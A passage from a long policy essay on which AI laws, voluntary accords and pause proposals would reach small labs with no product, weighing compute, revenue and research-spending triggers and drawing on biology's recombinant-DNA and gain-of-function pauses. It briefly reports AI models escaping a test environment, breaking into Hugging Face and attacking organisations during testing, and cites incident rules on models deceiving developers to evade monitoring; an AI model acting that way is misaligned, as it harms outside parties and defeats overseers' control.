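| Investment | Years | Visible, but shared with dozens of others | Easy to miss or absent |
| Chip orders | Months to over a year | Visible if large | Absent |
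| Hiring | Years | Visible | Visible only if the people are well known |
| Papers that stop | A year or more | Visible only in individuals' records | The same |
| Tests of fast learning | Up to two years, perhaps more | Only with the company's consent | Only with the group's consent |
| Reports by staff | Days to years | More than 50 possible sources | Fifteen possible sources |

Outsiders can see investment and hiring at well-funded companies even when there is no revenue, and that is enough to produce a list of a few dozen companies. Such a list is far more manageable than 42,000 papers a month, and an official could visit every company on it within a year. It would identify the companies to watch, but it wouldn't indicate when a jump in capability was likely. SSI, for example, has looked much the same from outside since 2024. Evidence about timing would have to come from tests or staff.

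If a small group spends little, the only signals outsiders are likely to have are the movements of known researchers and a warning from someone on the team. They may have no warning at all if the team's members are unknown and loyal.

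## Which laws and agreements reach a laboratory with no product?

Outsiders who can't see a laboratory's tests might learn about its progress if the law required the laboratory to report it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI, and the European Union has passed the AI Act. Whether a company has duties under these laws depends mostly on how much compute it uses in training, how much it earns, and whether it has released a model.

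Imagine a laboratory in San Francisco with offices in New York and Chicago. It has raised $5 billion, earned nothing and released nothing. Its largest training run used 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth as many as GPT-4's. The table shows which duties begin as its circumstances change. (California's law is already in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in stages from the same date.)

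| The laboratory's situation | State laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| As described | None | None |
| Releases its existing model | None | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training material, if the model is general-purpose |
| Earns over $500 million a year from that model | None | No change |
| Instead starts a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations and releases nothing | Incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protection for some whistleblowers (except in New York) | Probably none |
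| Releases the larger model | Also a short public report | Also risk assessment, incident reports and security |
| Earns over $500 million a year from the larger model | Also a safety framework, regular risk summaries and, in Illinois, outside audits | No change |

In the three states, the law does not cover a laboratory before it has begun an unusually large training run, even if it has released a product or has large sales.

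### Below the compute threshold

A compute threshold is a legal trigger set at a given number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's SB 53 sets it at 10²⁶ (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law applies the threshold to foundation models, which have broad training data, a general purpose and the flexibility to adapt to many tasks. A foundation model above the threshold is a frontier model, and a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training one. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

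The other two states, New York and Illinois, use almost the same definitions. New York adopted them by amending its RAISE Act with a bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) includes them in its engrossed version, the text that one chamber sends to the other.

Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, but only for the model they modify. For example, a laboratory running an evolutionary search could train a thousand separate designs from scratch with 10²⁴ operations each. It would use ten times the threshold overall without any one model crossing it.

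Whether these laws would apply to a brain-like system also depends on whether Byrnes or Greenblatt is right about efficiency. Byrnes's estimate of 2 × 10²² operations is 5,000 times below the threshold, while Greenblatt's inefficient early version, at about 3 × 10²⁶, would be about three times the threshold. Even above the threshold, a company whose system had learned from its own experience in a simulated world could argue that the system was not a foundation model because it had no "broad data set".

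Large companies could also do this kind of work without the rules applying to it. Anthropic and Google have to publish safety frameworks, but the state laws only require those frameworks to cover frontier models. If a small team at either company trained a brain-like system on ten chips, the company's existing duties would not cover that system.

### What a large run changes

If the laboratory starts a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it then has to report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. These include deaths or injuries from a loss of control, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A sudden jump in capability is not itself an incident, so the laboratory would not have to tell anyone if its model became superhuman overnight without causing such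 an incident.

Enforcement is weak at this stage because the civil penalties for failing to report an incident apply only to large frontier developers. A laboratory without revenue that concealed an incident would break the law in all three states but would not face those fines.

The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois are stronger. They bar a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. In California the employee can sue, and a court can order the company to stop retaliating. But the rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who notices a startling result may not qualify, and a team of fifteen may have nobody in such a role.

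In the earlier example, a team of fifteen had a 26% chance of producing a warning within a year. Suppose legal protection doubles a person's chance of speaking out from 2% to 4%. Protecting one member would raise the team's chance only to 28%, while protecting all fifteen would raise it to 46%.

### What release and revenue change

A frontier developer that releases a model must publish a transparency report. For a company below the revenue threshold, the report must include the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. None of these items describes how capable or dangerous the model is.

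Giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as a release. This exception arguably covers an investor who tries an unreleased model to judge whether it works, so a laboratory could show its results to investors for years without publishing a report.

Once the laboratory counts as large, it must explain publicly how it assesses catastrophic risk, including risk from using its models internally. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of that internal risk, normally every three months. Of the state duties, this one is the most likely to give officials some warning before a release. The summaries are exempt from public-records laws, so the public would not see them.

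New York and Illinois also require large developers to name their main owners. Under the engrossed text of SB 315, developers must publish a framework and undergo annual audits by a firm with no financial interest in them, both starting in January 2028. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

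The revenue test delays all of this. A laboratory that started selling in February 2027 and passed $500 million in August would not count as large until January 2028. A laboratory like the one Byrnes imagines might reach superintelligence before then without selling anything.

A wealthy backer does not necessarily change this. A backer's revenue counts only if the backer is an affiliate, meaning that it controls the laboratory, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A parent company would usually qualify, but an investor with a small stake would not.

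### Before a release in Europe

The AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model based on its capabilities or number of users. That power would help if a highly efficient new method produced a capable model below the threshold, but the resulting duties apply only once a company places the model on the European market. This means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, whether paid or free.

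The EU AI Act largely leaves companies free before they release a product. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists research, development and prototyping before release among the exemptions. Apollo Research, which studies the safety of advanced AI, concludes that this exemption covers both pretraining and the training that follows it.

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, which could be before training ends. But the Act defines the provider of a general-purpose model as someone who places it on the market. A laboratory with no plans to sell anything could reasonably argue that it wasn't a provider and owed no notice.

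It is less clear whether the Act applies when only the laboratory's own staff use the model. For AI systems, the Act covers "putting into service", which can include a company's own use. Apollo Research points out that the corresponding phrase for general-purpose models mentions only placing them on the market. One could therefore argue that purely internal use falls outside the Act, even if the model does most of the laboratory's research.

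Small research groups can become subject to the AI Act by sharing their work openly. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who post their work on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face alongside their papers may be liable under the Act. A university group that shares a modest model could therefore have legal duties that a secretive laboratory with $5 billion does not.

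A dispute that began in 2026 may show how far the research exemption goes. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but that its AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The article also reports that lawyers say the exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

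By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources think the escapes might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

A victory for the Commission would do little to bring a laboratory with no product under the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic already have models on the European market, so they are providers with a duty to assess risks, and the dispute is about whether that duty covers their internal tests. A company that had never released a model would not have that duty. If the Act did apply to it, it could be fined even without sales, because the maximum fine is 3% of yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

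### Federal arrangements and resident evaluators

No US federal law imposes comparable duties, but the government made several arrangements with companies in 2026. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That period would never begin for a laboratory that didn't plan a release.

The government soon went beyond requests when the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Officials might be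 able to use similar powers against a company with no revenue, but they would first have to know that it had a model worth controlling.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September, has a similar gap because it covers only the companies that signed it, and none of them is a laboratory without a product. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. Five of the six companies develop leading models, and Nvidia supplies most of the industry's chips.

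Placing outside evaluators inside a company comes closer to solving the problem than any other voluntary scheme. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

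Evaluators with this kind of access could look at loss curves, failed experiments and swap tests long before a laboratory had anything to sell, and the arrangement doesn't depend on compute or revenue. But the laboratory has to agree to it, and one with patient investors and no product has much less reason to do so than Anthropic or OpenAI, which have customers and regulators to reassure.

### Why lawmakers chose compute and revenue

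With SB 53, the California legislature wanted to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether companies can tell if they qualify before they start training, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria because developers have to plan a large run in advance, while revenue appears in a company's accounts.

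Political bargaining narrowed the law further. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments made to address opponents' concerns raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the department will make annual recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can act on them.

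New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, however much compute they use. If a university laboratory in New York developed the missing theory of the cortex, the act would not apply to that research.

The compute threshold will exempt fewer companies as large training runs become common. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. More small firms will then be exempt only because their revenue is below the revenue threshold, including any that are close to a sudden jump in capability.

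### Regulating by company or by research spending

The main criticism of compute thresholds is that the amount of compute a method uses only loosely indicates what it can do. Better algorithms brought an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. If that rate continued, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴, the imaginary laboratory's largest run, in about five years. A new paradigm could bring the same hundredfold reduction at once.

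California's lawmakers wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". If a line of research shows little value until it crosses a capability threshold, evidence that new legislation is needed might not appear until the jump in capability.

Laws could regulate the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They suggest spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. Such a rule could cover everything a company does, including small experiments that no compute threshold would catch.

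New York's original act did contain a spending test, which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes as more than $100 million in compute costs, on top of the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A company with small runs would still have stayed outside the act, however much it spent on research. The amendment replaced this test for large developers with the revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

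A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would count a model as frontier if it passed either the compute test or the cost test. The difference may be small. At the prices in the comment under Byrnes's essay, 10²⁶ operations cost about $67 million, so a $100 million run would exceed the compute threshold anyway. To cover the imaginary laboratory, a law would have to count its whole research budget, including salaries and failed experiments.

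A law that applied to any company spending more than $100 million a year on AI research would cover the laboratory even if it had no product, release or large training run. If the laboratory spread its $5 billion over five years, it would spend $1 billion a year and be covered from the start. Safe Superintelligence would very probably be covered too. So would a small brain-inspired project inside Google, because the threshold would apply to the whole company's AI research spending. Checking this figure need not be harder than checking revenue, since many companies already add up their research costs to claim tax credits.

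The same law would cover hedge funds, carmakers and drug companies that spend heavily on specialised AI. Lawmakers could limit it to research aimed at general intelligence, but companies would then have a reason to understate their aims. Lawmakers would also need to put a value on chips that an investor supplied in exchange for shares, and to add together the budgets of related companies. Otherwise, a laboratory could stay below the threshold by rearranging its finances.

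The team of fifteen would still not be covered, because it spends about $7.5 million a year, less than a tenth of the threshold. A $5 million threshold would cover it, along with a great many start-ups and university groups of the kind that lawmakers set out to protect. At that level, a short annual declaration might be a tolerable burden, but an outside audit would not.

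## How should a pause or slowdown treat research with no commercial value yet?

Existing laws mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents. Since October 2025, campaigners, researchers and AI companies have proposed halting or slowing the most advanced AI. Most had large language models in mind, and few have said what should happen to a small experiment on a new way for AI to learn.

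### What the proposals cover

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is the shortest and broadest. Its signers want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until development has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it would proceed safely and controllably (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" (quoted in Zvi, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*).

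The Statement's prohibition depends on what a laboratory is building, so low compute and zero revenue would not exempt anyone. Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligence, would clearly have to stop. A neuroscientist simulating a patch of cortex could probably continue, even though Byrnes would consider that work more dangerous than most. The Statement does not define when an experiment becomes development.

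A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft agreement between countries that tries to define it. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Countries would also have to stop research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. That rule would cover a promising new learning method at any scale.

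This agreement would require supervision of Byrnes's training run of 2 × 10²² operations, but the supervisors might never learn of it, because the run could be done on chips that nobody has to register. Sixteen H100s working at 40% of their top speed could finish it in about five weeks. The researchers who proposed the agreement concede that new development methods could make it less effective.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter of July 2026, asks for much less. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help building tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The tools would "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the wording quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The letter's proposal would not affect a few people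 designing small experiments by hand, because their work is neither automated nor at the frontier. Willison (2026) lists Sutskever, whose company has no product, among the signers.

The letter also leaves open what pacing would involve. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows, and warns that policymakers may reach for a flawed version if nobody works out a good one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest four versions:

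- a temporary halt to improving frontier models, perhaps by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results the company publishes
- a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier
- a maximum level of risk, judged by outside assessors, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month

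The minimum shares would leave 5% of a company's computing power free. If it had 500,000 chips, that would be 25,000, or 2,500 times as many as Byrnes thinks a new paradigm needs. The risk limit would in principle cover small experiments too, but the assessors would have to put a number on a method that doesn't work yet. (A risk of 1% a month also adds up to about 11% a year.)

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation instead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and that officials could block training runs as well as releases. Parekh adds that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute. Capability thresholds are better suited than compute limits to research that shows little value until a sudden jump in capability,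 since an efficient system can become very capable without much compute. But a capability threshold has no effect until somebody tests the system, and a laboratory that looked far from the frontier would not have to allow tests.

Amodei's proposal to wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one could matter more. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's promise not to use the new model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The promise defines this research by its purpose, so it should cover toy experiments on a new paradigm at Anthropic, although staff could continue them with an older model. Häggström finds 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach the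 level he fears, in which case six waits would add only 84 days. In Byrnes's fastest case, a single training run reaches that level, so a wait between models would add no time.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text that is calculated from its loss, as a shared measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Nobody could apply a perplexity limit to a system that doesn't predict text. OpenAI's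 other test, whether people can still monitor what a model does, would work for any paradigm, but a toy model would pass it easily.

### Could a campaign against language models speed up their replacement?

Byrnes wants general intelligence to arrive later, but in *Foom & Doom 1* he doubts that existing campaigns will delay it. He thinks progress depends on researchers who play with toy models and post the results online. These researchers can present themselves as allies because they dislike the language models that campaigners attack. Byrnes says almost everyone he can think of in this line of work already describes it in safety-sounding terms such as "controllability" and "robustness". He considers them sincere but mistaken, and expects them to convince regulators as well as themselves.

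He gives examples of the language but no case in which a campaign moved money or people into such research, though it could happen. Scott Alexander expects the leading laboratories to try other proposals if language models stop improving. A ban on larger language models would put them in the same position, with thousands of researchers and enormous data centres free for other work. Campaigners can reduce this risk by choosing their words carefully. For example, the Statement on Superintelligence doesn't mention any particular kind of AI, so researchers can't cite it in support of their work merely because they dislike language models.

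Slowing language models would also have two effects that Byrnes's objection leaves out. It would limit how much they can help people look for a new paradigm, and it would keep the commercial standard from rising, so a new method could show its value earlier. In the translation example, the new method caught up in month 80, but it would have taken until month 100 if the established product had been gaining a fifth of a point a month. Freezing the established product can therefore bring forward the new method's first sales, which are a warning signal that everybody can see.

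Byrnes calls controlling the toy models directly "a hell of an ask" and thinks it so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He expects that once the paradigm is known, tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. Knowing where all the giant data centres are would then help only slightly.

### How much would limits on compute delay?

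Supporters of compute limits can reply that most routes to general intelligence need a large training run at some stage, even if small experiments come first. Whether that includes brain-like AI depends again on Byrnes's and Greenblatt's estimates of efficiency. Suppose an official has no idea who is right and treats every order of magnitude between 2 × 10²² and 3 × 10²⁶ operations as equally likely. The chance that a limit of *L* operations blocks the decisive run is then

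log(3 × 10²⁶ / *L*) / log(3 × 10²⁶ / 2 × 10²²)

A limit of 10²⁶ operations would have an 11% chance of blocking it, 10²⁵ a 35% chance and 10²⁴ a 59% chance. The reply is therefore reasonable for someone who is unsure, but it gives no protection in the case that worries Byrnes. To cover that case, the limit would have to be below 2 × 10²² operations. Training the 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3 took slightly more than that in 2020, and would now cost about $15,000 at the prices in the comment under Byrnes's essay. A ban at that level would stop much ordinary university research.

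Even much higher limits draw objections. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a bill drafted by Anthropic that treats models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A training run of that size would cost about $7 million at the same prices, which many start-ups can afford, so he has a point about how many companies the limit could come to cover.

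Compute limits could also slow the search for a new method, before any final training run, if good ideas show their value only at large scale. That was true of the most valuable improvements to language models, but Byrnes expects ideas for brain-like AI to show their value at small scale.

### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have twice interrupted research that had little or no commercial value at the time. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different organisms. One could have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other involved splicing in DNA from animal viruses. Nobody had shown that the results would be dangerous, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

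In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They matched the precautions to the estimated risk. Experiments that seemed safe needed only good laboratory practice, riskier ones needed secure rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab, and a few remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into rules for its grant holders in 1976 and began relaxing them two years later, as the feared accidents did not happen.

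The alarm was probably false, but the halt lasted only seven months. The rules that followed pushed some work elsewhere. In 1978 the American rules required a Harvard team to use a maximum-security laboratory to clone the human insulin gene, so the team flew to one at Porton Down in England. Genentech, a new company, got bacteria to make human insulin first. Its collaborators had built the gene from chemicals, a method the rules did not cover. This is an early example of the effect Byrnes fears, in which restricting one method gives an advantage to people using another.

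The second pause concerned gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities, often to find out how a pandemic might begin. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause affected 21 existing projects. NIH later let ten of them continue, so the original wording had covered a lot of work that officials did not want to stop. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of individual proposals. People continued to argue about the research, and President Trump ordered another halt to funding in May 2025.

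During the pause, NIH allowed a grant for coronavirus research in Wuhan to go ahead on the condition that the researchers stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as much as the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth Alliance, which held the grant, had not reported such a result promptly. EcoHealth disputed this. The limit was clear and numerical, but NIH relied on the researchers it was restricting to measure the growth themselves.

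Both pauses worked mainly through public money. Berg's colleagues depended on grants, and a biologist could easily tell whether an experiment involved the forbidden combinations of DNA. The neolabs have private investors, and an experiment on a new learning method uses the same chips and much the same software as other AI research.

### Exempt, notify, test, conceal or ban?

| Option | Cost of false alarms | Enforceability | Risk of advertising the idea | Work moving elsewhere |
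|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt early research | None | Nothing to enforce | None | None |
| Require notice | A short form | Good at funded companies | Low if officials keep notices secret | Little |
| Require tests before each increase in scale | Days or weeks of delay | Fair, with access to the system | Low to moderate | Some |
| Restrict publication | Slower science and fewer checks by others | Poor online | High if the gap is noticeable | Some |
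| Ban named lines of research | Whole projects | Poor for small teams | High | Most |

Exempting research with no commercial value yet makes sense if progress is incremental, because useful products would bring the work under other rules in good time. If Byrnes is right, though, the exemption would cover the only stage at which anyone could still act. It also gives laboratories a reason to keep their work in the exempt category, as happened in the insulin race.

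A pause could require groups doing this research to file a short declaration every year. If 5,000 groups filed and an official spent an hour on each declaration, three people could read them all. A useful declaration would describe how the system learns, the size of its largest run, and any sudden improvement on unfamiliar tasks. The declarations would also give officials a list of whom to call when something changed, which they now lack for small teams. This would miss secretive groups that chose not to file, and even an honest group might not realise how close its system was to a capability threshold.

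Testing before each increase in scale comes closest to the Asilomar approach of matching precautions to risk. Suppose the rule required a test before every increase of up to tenfold in training compute. A team going from 10¹⁸ operations to Byrnes's 2 × 10²² would have to pass five tests. If each test had a 5% false-alarm rate and the errors were independent, about 23% of harmless projects would fail at least one. All of those projects would be lost if a failure meant stopping permanently. If each failure led only to a two-week second look, the average harmless project would be delayed by half a week.

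Testing every project would take more time. Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" when rival companies are only a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Five compulsory two-week waits would add up to ten weeks. Small runs need much shorter checks, perhaps a day of unfamiliar tasks and, where the system can improve itself, a swap test.

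A rule triggered by size would also miss a jump that comes from a better design. Olsson's one-layer transformers gained an ability from one extra parameter per attention head, with no meaningful increase in scale. The rule would have to cover major design changes as well, but researchers make those far more often than large increases in scale and have no agreed way to measure them. Some tests would also have to happen during training. AlphaGo Zero went from amateur to champion level in 33 hours, so weekly inspections could have missed the whole transition.

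Restricting publication targets the stage that Byrnes considers the bottleneck. Withholding one result on graphite probably hindered the German reactor programme, although the silence about fission also helped to alert Flerov. In biology, a US advisory board asked two journals in late 2011 to leave out the details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The request made the studies famous, the board changed its mind within months, and both papers appeared in 2012. A government that censored an AI paper would likewise draw its rivals' attention to it. Researchers can do better by keeping quiet before outsiders notice the result, but this also removes one of the few warning signals outsiders have.

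Lifland and colleagues would require safety research to be published, with limited exceptions, so that companies gain nothing by disguising capabilities research as safety research. This is sensible for improvements that only a company with a huge data centre can use. But publishing a method that runs on ten chips would make it available to everyone, so the exceptions would have to cover such methods.

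A ban on particular lines of research must describe them. "Brain-like learning" would include much of neuroscience, but ambitious people could learn from a narrower description exactly where to look. Byrnes has already published the general idea in his essays, though not a working method. Research that needs only ten chips could also move abroad easily. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal them. That argument is weaker for a foreign group with its own theory of the cortex, which would not need an American model.

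The case for a ban becomes much stronger once a system has shown something alarming, such as learning unfamiliar tasks far faster than expected for its size. Officials could then halt that project for a few weeks while outside specialists repeated the test, and extend the halt to similar work only if the specialists confirmed the result. Berg's committee asked for a general halt without such evidence, but its field was small and most of its members knew one another. For AI, a rule that combines confidential notice with short tests would put fewer harmless projects at risk and give officials a specific result to act on before they had to single out a whole line of research.
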